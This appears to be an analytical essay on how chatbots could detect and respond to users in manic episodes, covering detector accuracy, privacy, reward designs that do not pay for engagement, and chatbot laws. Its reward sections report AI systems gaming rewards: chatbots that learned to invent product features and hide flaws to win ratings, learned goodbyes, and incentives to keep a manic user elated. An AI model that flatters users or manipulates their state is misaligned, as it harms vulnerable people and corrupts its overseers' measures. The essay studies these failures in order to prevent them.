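Before a chatbot can respond differently to mania, a detector has to identify the users who may have it. Suppose the detector flags 90% of ill users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 70 in every 100,000. The detector would flag 63 of them, but it would also flag 1% of the other 99,930, or about 1,000 people, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

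Higher specificity helps a great deal:

| Specificity | True flags per 100,000 users | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63 | 999 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 63 | 100 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 63 | 10 | 86% |

The table assumes 90% sensitivity throughout, which is optimistic because developers usually raise specificity by requiring clearer signs of mania, and so miss more people whose signs are faint. Those people may be in the first days of an episode, when a change in the chatbot's tone could help most. OpenAI accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

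OpenAI's detector must be more specific than the one in the example if its 0.07% is a direct count of flagged users. A detector with 99% specificity would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were ill. To flag only 0.07%, a detector would need a specificity of at least 99.93%. OpenAI has not published the detector's sensitivity, so the number of manic users it misses is unknown.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on what the company does with a flag. For every manic user it finds, the example detector flags about sixteen people who are not ill. Asking flagged users about their sleep is worthwhile if it helps a manic user more than sixteen times as much as it annoys a well one, which seems likely. Suspending the account or alerting a relative would fail the same test by a wide margin. The company could also keep flagged conversations out of its training data, and a user flagged by mistake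 would never notice.

If false flags were independent from week to week, 41% of well users would receive at least one in a year. In practice, the same people would probably receive them repeatedly, because the same habits would keep triggering the detector.

### Why well people look hypomanic

People can show a few signs of hypomania for ordinary reasons. Someone launching a product may write at two in the morning, jump between the budget and the slogan, and believe that the idea will change an industry. A doctoral student in the last week before a deadline may sleep four hours a night and talk about nothing else. A nurse on nights sends most of her messages while other people sleep.

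The finished work doesn't reliably show whether a user is manic either. The Society of Digital Psychiatry has published a teaching case about Daniel, a 27-year-old software developer with bipolar II disorder. Over three weeks of nightly sessions, a chatbot helped him turn a book project into a manuscript of more than 200 pages that united consciousness, software, representation and Nietzsche. The society points out that hypomanic overproduction is already hard to distinguish from real creative work, and that a chatbot makes the result look more polished. A detector given only the manuscript might classify it as the work of an ambitious amateur philosopher.

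People who have the illness can also find mania hard to recognise. Parrott, in *Is This Mania, What I Have, Or Is This Superintelligence?*, writes from her own experience of bipolar disorder that mania and creativity can look almost the same. For her, the difference is whether she can keep up the work afterwards or crashes, but a detector has to be applied before either has happened.

### Comparing people with themselves

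Daniel's history contained better clues than his manuscript. After two years of stability, he was sleeping two or three hours a night without feeling tired and had dropped his usual commitments. He had also spent ten days cutting down his lamotrigine, which he took to prevent episodes, because he thought it was dulling his mind.

A chatbot company could look for similar changes by comparing each user with their own usual pattern, as the phone studies did. Over several weeks, it could learn when a user normally writes, how long the nightly gap between messages lasts and how many new projects come up. Messages from the night nurse at four in the morning would then not look unusual, because she normally writes at that hour.

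A second sign of this kind could make flags far more accurate. Suppose the nightly gap shortens sharply in half of manic users and 5% of well users. Requiring both signs would clear 95% of the well users flagged by the first detector. That would leave about 32 true flags and 50 false ones per 100,000 users, so 39% of flags would be right instead of 6%. But it would also lose half of the true flags. The calculation also overstates the improvement, because it assumes that the two signs are independent in well people. The student with a deadline and someone who has just fallen in love both write excitedly and sleep less for the same reason.

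Time helps to distinguish a manic person from a student working to a deadline. After the deadline, the student should sleep for twelve hours, while the manic person may start something new. But waiting two weeks for this evidence would miss the period when a reply might matter most. New users also have no baseline, and some people use several accounts or several companies' chatbots.

The loss of privacy affects every user, because a company can't know in advance whose baseline it will need. A record of nightly gaps between messages is in effect a sleep diary, kept for hundreds of millions of people who came for recipes or help with code. It could also reveal shift work, a new baby or an affair. An inferred label such as "possibly manic" is even more sensitive. It may be wrong, the user may never learn of it, and an employer, insurer or opposing lawyer might want it.

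A company could reduce these risks by keeping only a few summary numbers, calculating them on the user's device, deleting them after two months and barring their use for advertising. The safest option is to ask permission, but people who already worry about their mood are the most likely to agree. Someone who has never heard of hypomania would probably ignore the request.

### What a good reply would do

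A chatbot responds well to a user who is probably manic by slowing the conversation down. It keeps its reply short, takes up one subject even if the user raises several, and starts no new project. It asks about sleep, suggests delaying decisions that are hard to reverse, and gives the person an easy place to stop.

Suppose it is ten to four in the morning, and the woman from the earlier examples writes that her pitch is finished, that she has slept nine hours since Monday, and that she has never felt better. She wants a name for a second company and a letter moving her savings into the first. The chatbot could answer, "Your pitch will still be here tomorrow, and nothing in it has to be done tonight. Nine hours since Monday is very little sleep. Is that unusual for you? I'd leave the savings and the second company until you've slept and talked to someone who knows you well. This is a good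 place to stop."

If she writes back that she isn't tired and that sleep is for people without ideas, it could reply: "Your ideas will still be there tomorrow. It's worth telling a doctor in the morning that you're wide awake after so little sleep, even if you feel great. I'll leave the letter for now. Good night."

The reply focuses on sleep because lost sleep has the best evidence as a cause of mania. Asking whether this is unusual gets a baseline from the woman, so the company running the chatbot doesn't need to have kept months of her data. The chatbot doesn't argue about whether her own company is a good idea, since conflict may agitate her. It also avoids telling her that she is manic. Reese and colleagues consider labelling the user a fault because it can stigmatise people and put them off treatment. A chatbot working from a few messages may also be wrong. If she had told it about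 her bipolar disorder, it could instead remind her of the plan she made with her doctor.

Ending the conversation like this would be wrong for someone in danger. A person in a mixed episode can be energetic and suicidal at once, and the chatbot should then stay in the conversation and direct them to urgent help.

A company that trained for such replies would also have to watch for shortcuts. If graders mainly looked for a mention of sleep and a farewell, the chatbot could learn to tell everybody to go to bed, much as Meta's versions trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving. The test set should therefore include people who are well and working late, and the chatbot should be penalised for lecturing them.

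Nobody appears to have tested replies like these on people in a manic episode. Each part of the reply has a reason behind it, but the woman might open another chatbot instead.

### Break reminders

A company can interrupt long sessions without detecting illness. In August 2025 OpenAI began using a pop-up to tell users they had been chatting for a while and ask whether it was a good time for a break. The version it showed had two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither labelled as a way to stop.

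When OpenAI introduced the reminders, it did not publish evidence that they work and said only that it would keep adjusting when and how they appear. A year later, the GPT-5.6 system card still listed encouraging breaks as one of the protections for teenagers, but did not report whether this changed how long they used ChatGPT.

Break reminders probably have little effect in mania. They help people who have lost track of time and would like to stop. A manic person may know exactly what time it is and feel no wish to rest, and so is likely to choose "Keep chatting". A trigger based on session length also treats three hours of afternoon coding the same as three hours in the middle of the night. It would miss many people with OCD who seek reassurance, because their visits may be short but frequent. A limit on answering the same question again would suit them better.

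OpenAI could test cheaply whether the reminder gets people to stop. If 30% of users still writing at 2 a.m. would stop within ten minutes without it, a trial with about 8,400 such users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 32%. The more important result would be whether people who saw the reminder stayed away long enough to sleep or came back before 3 a.m.

### The case against paternalism

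Most of the people a mania detector flags would be well, and some of them would be insulted if a chatbot asked about their sleep. Adults are entitled to stay up all night writing a book, whether or not it is good. People wrongly flagged might also get worse help. If the chatbot postponed a student's last chapter until morning, the student could miss the deadline.

People with bipolar disorder have more to lose, because a chatbot could treat every good mood as a symptom. If someone mentions her diagnosis once, to ask about a drug interaction, the chatbot might become cautious whenever she is excited. She would soon learn not to mention it, and the company would lose the most useful information it could have. She might also lose a tool that helps her when she is depressed. Parrott used ChatGPT to finish work when depression made writing impossible, and to examine her thoughts when they were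 spiralling.

Parrott compares chatbots to ever-faster cars without seatbelts and complains that ChatGPT never says "maybe sleep on it", so she is not asking companies to leave people like her alone. For her own part, she checks whether she is waking at three to write to it, whether she can keep up the pace, and whether the work brings her back to other people or draws her further into herself. She objects both to those who dismiss the danger and to those who think the technology can only do harm. This is the view of one person who has had a psychotic episode, and people who have not had one may want less protection.

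Daniel himself did not want to stop his nightly sessions. He called the chatbot a "thought partner" and those weeks the most productive of his life. But when he was well, he had described this same pattern, in which he starts something huge, doesn't sleep, and finds a week later that it is nonsense. He had ranked his own warning signs and had twice called his clinician early when his sleep began to get worse. A company that respected only his wishes at three in the morning would be overruling the ones he had held for the previous two years.

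This suggests letting people set limits while they are well. Daniel could have told the chatbot not to start new projects after midnight, to ask about his medication if he said he had never thought so clearly, and to wait a day before accepting any change to these instructions. The company would not need a secret detector, because he would have named the warning signs and agreed to the response. Some users would still avoid the limits by opening a new account.

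Limits set in advance would not help a person in a first episode, who has had no reason to set any. A company has to choose a default for that person without their consent, and the low accuracy of detection is a reason to choose a mild one. The chatbot could ask about sleep and suggest leaving large decisions until morning, but go on helping if the user says that all is well, though some manic users would say this and carry on.

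## Reward designs that do not pay for more talk

Training a chatbot to respond differently to mania helps only when the company recognises the illness. A change to the general reward could protect a manic user even if nobody notices that she is ill.

In the worked example, one manic woman sends 1,000 messages a week and 999 ordinary users send 40 each. She supplies 2.4% of the messages and 56% of the hearts. A new version of the chatbot that raised her weekly total to 1,500 would raise depth (average use) by 1.2%. Users who are well also slightly prefer "tell me more" to "it is late, sleep first". A better objective would give a version no credit for her extra messages, and would give the advice to sleep a high score when it is good advice. Most of the candidates are much better at removing the credit than at rewarding good advice.

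### Taking usage and ratings out of the reward

The most direct change is to train only on paid annotators' judgements, with separate rewards for safety and accuracy. The woman's hearts and return visits would then not raise any reply's score.

The company would lose some useful information, because a user knows whether a recipe worked and an annotator does not. The annotators' instructions can also make engagement a goal again, as they did when Meta asked its annotators which reply was more engaging.

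Even if a company trains its chatbot without usage data, it can still favor usage when it chooses which version to release. Suppose it trains ten candidates this way and releases the one whose users write most. On average, the winner will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the candidates' mean in how much its users write. If that amount has a correlation of 0.5 with a candidate's habit of inviting more talk, the winner will also be, on average, about 0.77 standard deviations above the mean in that habit. Eight such releases, each starting from the last winner and with the same spread of candidates, would shift the habit by about six standard deviations.

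To prevent this, a company could use message counts only to detect faults. Engineers would investigate a sharp fall, but a rise would not count in a version's favor. Under this rule, they would probably still have noticed Meta's failed version 12, whose active users wrote less.

### Counting people instead of messages

A company that wants to keep usage in its objective can cap the number of messages it counts from each person. With a cap of 200 a week, the woman's share falls from 2.4% to 0.5% (200 of 40,160). Depth is 40.16 whether she sends 1,000 messages or 1,500, so the version that kept her writing scores no higher. The cap does not affect the other 999 users.

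Keeping only 200 of the replies she received, chosen at random, does less to limit her influence on the heart count, because she still contributes about 10 hearts to everyone else's 40, or 20% of the total. The company could also compare each heart with the same user's average rate that week. In the earlier example of mood mistaken for quality, this would correctly show that tone made no difference, because each person gave hearts to gushing and plain replies at the same rate. It would work less well if her mood changed during the week and the chatbot's tone changed with it.

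If the cap is above 150 messages a week, a person with hypomania who goes from 40 to 150 has all 110 extra messages counted toward the reward. Lowering the cap to 40 would exclude those messages, but it would also hide any real improvement that led ordinary users to write more.

Capping how much each user counts toward the reward does not change what users prefer. If everyone in the example counted equally, "tell me more" would still score higher than the advice to sleep, because users who are well prefer it too. The chatbot would still ask the woman for more at three in the morning, though it would no longer get extra reward each time she answered.

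### What return visits can show

A reward that counts days of use instead of messages gives nothing extra for a second message on the same day. OpenAI defends its interest in whether users return daily, weekly or monthly by saying that people come back to what is useful. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a good theoretical argument for this view, applied to social media. It compares a platform to a host who sees guests empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though some of the guests wish they had stopped eating.

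Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered one. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, if it appeals, moves straight on to the next. The considered self decides whether to visit at all, knowing that impulse may prolong the visit. Let *v* be the average value of an item to the considered self and *W* the value of spending the same time elsewhere. After each item, the considered self still wants more with probability *q*, and impulse carries the user on regardless with probability *p*. In the basic version of the model, the expected net value of a visit works out as

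(v − W) / (1 − q) − W · p / (1 − p)

The first term covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the time lost after they had seen enough. If *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the user wants ten items on average. When *p* is 0.8, the average visit lasts 14 items and is worth 1 to the user. If the platform finds more tempting material and *p* rises to 0.9, the average visit lasts 19 items and is worth −4. Session length rises by more than a third, but a user who understands that the visits leave them worse off will stop coming. Kleinberg and colleagues use the model to explain why people with very high engagement sometimes delete their accounts.

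Return visits can therefore reveal a harm that session length hides, provided that the considered self judges well, but mania affects that self too. Suppose that during her episode the woman thinks sleep is nearly worthless and sets *W* at 0.2. With *p* at 0.9, each visit seems worth 11.2 to her, so she comes back every night, though she loses 4 each time by the value she puts on sleep when well.

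The model also fails for compulsive reassurance-seeking, but for a different reason. In the model, only the considered self can open the app, yet someone with OCD may open it while knowing that another visit will not help.

Longer release tests would not solve the problem for mania either. If the woman normally used the chatbot three days a week and used it daily while manic, a version that prolonged her episode by two weeks would gain eight extra days of use. Return visits are still a better measure than message counts for most people, most of the time, but a company that relied on them would need some other way to protect users whose judgement is impaired.

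### Leaving out conversations that may involve mania

A company could use a detector to remove possibly manic users from its training data. The detector in the previous section caught 90% of ill users and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. In the worked example, it would probably remove the woman's 1,000 messages, along with about 400 from ten people who were well. Losing 1% of the ordinary data would hardly affect the chatbot.

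But the chatbot would then learn nothing from users like her, and training on users who are well would still make it more likely to say "tell me more". It would be better to keep the flagged conversations out of the reward and use some of them, with permission, to test how the chatbot responds.

A company running a release test should count flags raised during the test as an outcome, and exclude users only for flags from before it. Suppose each version has a million users, and 1,000 on the old version show signs of mania during the test, against 1,200 on the new one. Excluding everyone flagged during the test would hide that increase, which is the most important result.

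The detector would have to be very accurate for this to work. With the error rates above, a 20% increase in illness would raise the number of flags from about 10,890 with the old version to 11,070 with the new one. That difference is only 1.2 times the standard error, so it could easily be chance. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of well users instead of 1%, the same increase in illness would produce a difference of 2.9 times the standard error, which is fairly clear. A false-alarm rate that hardly matters for cleaning training data can therefore be too high for comparing the two versions.

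### Rewarding finished tasks

OpenAI also says it cares whether people leave having done what they came for. To turn this into a reward, a company could have a second model read each conversation, work out what the user wanted and judge whether they got it. It could also deduct a little for every message, so that helping the user in fewer messages scored higher. At a hundredth of a point per message, a night of 300 messages would lose three points, and a reply that led to another fifty would lose half a point.

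The deduction suits tasks such as getting a flight refund or a working spreadsheet, where the user benefits from finishing sooner. It suits open conversation much less, because someone who is grieving or lonely may have no task to finish. It could also teach the chatbot to cut conversations short, even with a suicidal person in a mixed episode who needs it to keep talking.

The company would have to score the proportion of requests met rather than the number, because a manic user may simply make more requests. If everyone completes one task for every five messages, the woman completes 200 tasks with her 1,000 messages in the week, and each of the others completes eight with 40. She then accounts for 2.4% of completed tasks, the same as her share of messages.

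Even rewarding a chatbot for the share of requests it meets could favour the wrong reply. When she asks for a letter moving her savings into her new company, a chatbot that writes it would score higher than one that suggests waiting until she has slept. A chatbot would also score well for reassuring someone about germs every time they ask. And if progress towards a goal can raise manic symptoms, as studies of life events suggest, an efficient assistant could make her worse faster than a talkative one. A task reward would need exceptions for harmful or repeated requests, which brings back the problem of recognising them.

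### Asking for the rating later

A rating given after the consequences are known should be less vulnerable to flattery. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. They argue that someone who rates advice immediately is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by making the prospects sound better than they are.

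They did not wait for real consequences. In their method:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy one of three products.
2. A language model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
3. A simulated judge sees that outcome and says which of two conversations served the customer better.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these judgements.

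The simulator does not rely on what the chatbot claimed, so the chatbot gains nothing by overselling a product. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on ratings given before the outcome was known. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell. The chatbots learned to invent good features and leave out bad ones.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in a shopping task. Participants had a fixed requirement to meet and chose from a few set questions, whose answers the researchers had generated beforehand.

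| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users liked the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the chat. A release test that collected only thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at that point would have missed a very large difference in how well the chatbots served people.

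This is the closest experiment to a reward based on longer-term benefit, but its setting differs from mania in two ways. The simulator can look up whether a television has the right resolution. Simulating the consequences of the woman's night would require data on how each reply changed her sleep and mood, which nobody has measured. Liang and colleagues also treat the customer's preferences as fixed, whereas mania changes the person giving the rating.

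Waiting for real ratings creates other problems. If a company asks each user about one conversation from the week, the woman supplies one rating in a thousand instead of 56% of the hearts. But if the company asks a week later, she may still be manic and give full marks. If it asks two months later, she may be depressed and blame herself and the chatbot for everything. The best time to ask is after she has recovered, but the company is unlikely to know when that is. By then she may have closed her account, or be too ashamed to reread what she wrote.

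One rating also gives little information about which of several hundred replies harmed her. If she rates the whole night two out of five, the reward model might lower the score of every reply equally, including the one that told her to sleep.

A more practical approach would be to recruit people with bipolar disorder while they are well, show them conversations from past episodes (their own or, with consent, other people's), and ask which reply they would have wanted at each point. The company could then get judgments of individual replies without waiting for anyone to recover. People who know their illness may not want the same replies as someone in a first episode, but their preferences are probably a better guide than a thumbs-up given during an episode. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures usefulness over the long term, but it gave no details of the method.

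### Penalising influence on the user

A deeper problem with later ratings is that a chatbot can do well on them by changing the person who will give them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same action can be good under one θ and bad under another.

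Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob would hate the idea, so the first step scores −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further step at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will change him despite the initial loss if it can plan three or more steps ahead.

A manic user similarly yields a lot of reward. In the worked example, the woman gives 50 hearts a week, while an average well user gives 0.04. A chatbot trained to maximise hearts over several months would get many more by keeping her manic. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case where the person can change only once and can't change back, such a system will always act to cause the change if the new state yields more reward on average and the system optimises over a long enough period. People do recover from mania, so the proof doesn't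 apply directly, but the incentive is the same while the episode lasts.

Training a chatbot over a shorter time horizon helps only partly. If it is rewarded only for the next ten minutes, it cannot learn to disrupt a user's sleep tonight so that she talks more tomorrow. But it can still learn which replies keep her typing now, and it won't learn about any later harm those replies do to her or the company.

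A company could instead subtract a penalty for changing the user's state. The reward becomes

r(x, y) − λ · D(θ, θ_ref)

where D is the distance between the user's state and some reference state, and λ sets how much that distance matters. The difficulty is in choosing the reference. Suppose a clinician would score the woman's mania at 2 when she is well and 16 at the start of this week, and that it would rise to 20 by the weekend if she had no chatbot. With an enthusiastic chatbot it reaches 26, and with a calming one it falls to 14. All of these scores are invented.

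| Reference state | Score | Distance with enthusiastic chatbot | Distance with calming chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When she is well | 2 | 24 | 12 |
| At the start of the week | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| This weekend, without a chatbot | 20 | 6 | 6 |

Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence on a person by comparison with the course her state would have taken if the AI had done nothing. This is a sensible test of whether a chatbot has changed someone. But a penalty based on it would apply equally to making an ill user better and making her worse, because illness is part of her natural course.

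Using her well state as the reference gives the right answer here, but the company has to know what she is like when well, and it would have no such record for somebody who first opened the app during an episode. The penalty would also discourage welcome changes. If a person became happier and more energetic after leaving a bad job, the penalty would favor replies that pull them back toward their old state.

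Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and conclude that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. Judging everything by the person's final state, as later ratings do, leaves the system free to shape that state, while judging by the initial state can keep the person in it. The most cautious objective allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. The manic woman might prefer silence to being told to sleep, and her well self might prefer silence to "tell me more", in which case the AI would have to stay silent.

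Another weakness is that the company would have to estimate mood from text, and the chatbot could lower the estimate without changing the mood, for example by steering the woman away from subjects that make her sound excited. Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. For a chatbot, a crude rule against making an elated, sleepless person more elated or sleepless may be more useful than a general penalty on influence.

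### Choices made while well

Somebody has to decide which of a person's states should count, and the person could do it in advance. In psychiatry, someone with bipolar disorder can write a self-binding directive while well, setting out how they want to be treated in a later episode even if they refuse at the time. This is also called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release. The directive typically includes the person's early warning signs.

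A chatbot version would be much more modest. Besides setting limits like those suggested for Daniel in the previous section, the user could ask the chatbot not to help move money at short notice. Developers would include these instructions in the conversation and reward the chatbot for following them when a later request conflicts with them. In the worked example, the reply "it is late, sleep first" could then score well because the woman had asked for it earlier, even if she disliked it at three in the morning.

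The clinical model depends on a person who can judge whether the warning signs have appeared. A chatbot has no such person to call on, so simple triggers such as "after midnight", which require only a clock, are safer than triggers such as "when I seem high", which require a diagnosis.

The approach can also lock people into a choice they no longer want. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget this and order her some. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have legitimately changed her mind, and the assistant has no formal way to tell which. The one-day delay suggested for Daniel would be enough for Alice's takeaway, but not for a manic episode that lasts weeks. The woman could instead specify that any change takes effect only after she has gone at least seven hours without sending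 a message on each of three nights. A limit could also expire after a year unless she renewed it.

Few people would set such limits. If 0.5% of users have bipolar disorder and one in ten of them sets limits, the limits would cover 0.05% of users and nobody in a first episode. They would be more useful if the company also studied which limits these users chose and made a mild version of the most common ones the default for everyone who writes through the night.

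### What the law requires

Very few laws affect what companies train chatbots for or which measures they use to choose between versions. An earlier version of California's companion chatbot bill, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have made operators take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The version that became law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains neither rule. It requires a reminder every three hours to take a break, but only for users the operator knows to be minors.

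Newer state laws go further, but also only for minors. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time a minor spends with an AI companion. Washington's law covers more, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and statements that discourage breaks (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

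The wording leaves gaps. A company that trained a companion chatbot to predict whether users would keep writing could hardly deny that it wanted them to, but a company whose chatbot learned to flatter from annotators' preferences could deny this, even though the replies might be identical. Washington Legislature's *ESHB 2225* concerns techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot, so it probably would not cover all-night help with a business plan, even if the user were fifteen.

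Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that another California law will limit how long minors can use chatbots. The governor signed the bill in September, and OpenAI supported it. A time limit works like the cap described above, except that it restricts the conversation itself and not just how much the conversation counts. Applying it doesn't require judging anyone's mental state. Of the four patients in the case reports described earlier, only the 13-year-old girl was young enough for rules like these to protect her.

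China's rules cover adults as well. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises measures that took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or design a service to cause addiction. These rules could apply directly to a training reward, since a chatbot trained for hearts or longer conversations may well learn to cater excessively to users. Providers also need separate consent before they train on sensitive personal information from conversations. That could keep some manic users' messages out of the training data, though a person in an expansive mood may consent readily.

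The measures exclude work assistants and question-answering services, so they might not apply to the woman's business planning. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has endangered someone's life or health. The measures give special protection to minors and the elderly, but not on the basis of mental illness. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for identifying vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and propose adding a person's mental condition.

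The European Union may eventually go further. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists the services this rule would cover, which range from social media to online games and do not include chatbots. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a separate ban on manipulative design would apply to any trader with an online interface, which would presumably include a chatbot company.

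The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than current law does. It would cover any misfortune or circumstance grave enough "to impair the consumer's judgment", which seems to fit a manic episode. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, so these terms could change.

### The cost to the company

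The commercial objection is that a company that stops pursuing engagement will lose users to a competitor that still pursues it, and its safer chatbot would not protect the users who leave. Meta's gains in depth show how much a company could lose, and OpenAI's "Code Orange" shows that even a market leader worries about losing users.

Some of the objectives in this section have only small drawbacks, however. In the worked example, a cap of 200 messages removes 2% of the messages from the count and leaves the company's information about its other 999 users intact. The company's incentives also depend on how it earns its money. If users pay a flat monthly fee, someone who sends 1,000 messages a week brings in the same revenue as someone who sends 40, but costs about 25 times as much to serve. OpenAI argues that its interests match its users' because people who get real help will subscribe for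 the long term. By that reasoning, it should want the woman to stop chatting and go to bed. The argument is weaker when a company earns money from advertising.

Changing the business model would not be enough. Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, and it still harms them because it treats what they do as evidence of what they want. A charity running a chatbot could make the same mistake with a manic user who keeps talking.

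### The objectives compared

The easiest improvement is a cap, combined with a rule that a version of the chatbot gets no credit for being used more. Neither would teach the chatbot to suggest sleep. To teach it that, the company needs judgements from people who are well. These could be clinicians, people who have recovered from an episode, or the user herself at an earlier time when she was well.

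| Objective | Effect in the worked example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No usage or ratings in the reward | Her hearts and visits count for nothing in training | Usage returns through release tests |
| Cap of 200 messages a week | Her share falls from 2.4% to 0.5%; the rise to 1,500 earns nothing | People still prefer enthusiastic replies |
| Return visits | She counts once a day, however much she writes | Mania also affects the decision to return |
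| Exclude possible mania | Probably removes her data, and 1% of other users' | Teaches the chatbot nothing about such users |
| Finished tasks | Long conversations earn nothing extra | Writing the savings letter counts as success |
| Later ratings | One rating replaces 50 hearts | She may still be ill, or may never answer |
| Penalty on influence | Depends on the reference state | Can penalise helping her recover |
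| Choices made while well | Advice to sleep scores well if she asked for it | Misses first episodes; few would use it |
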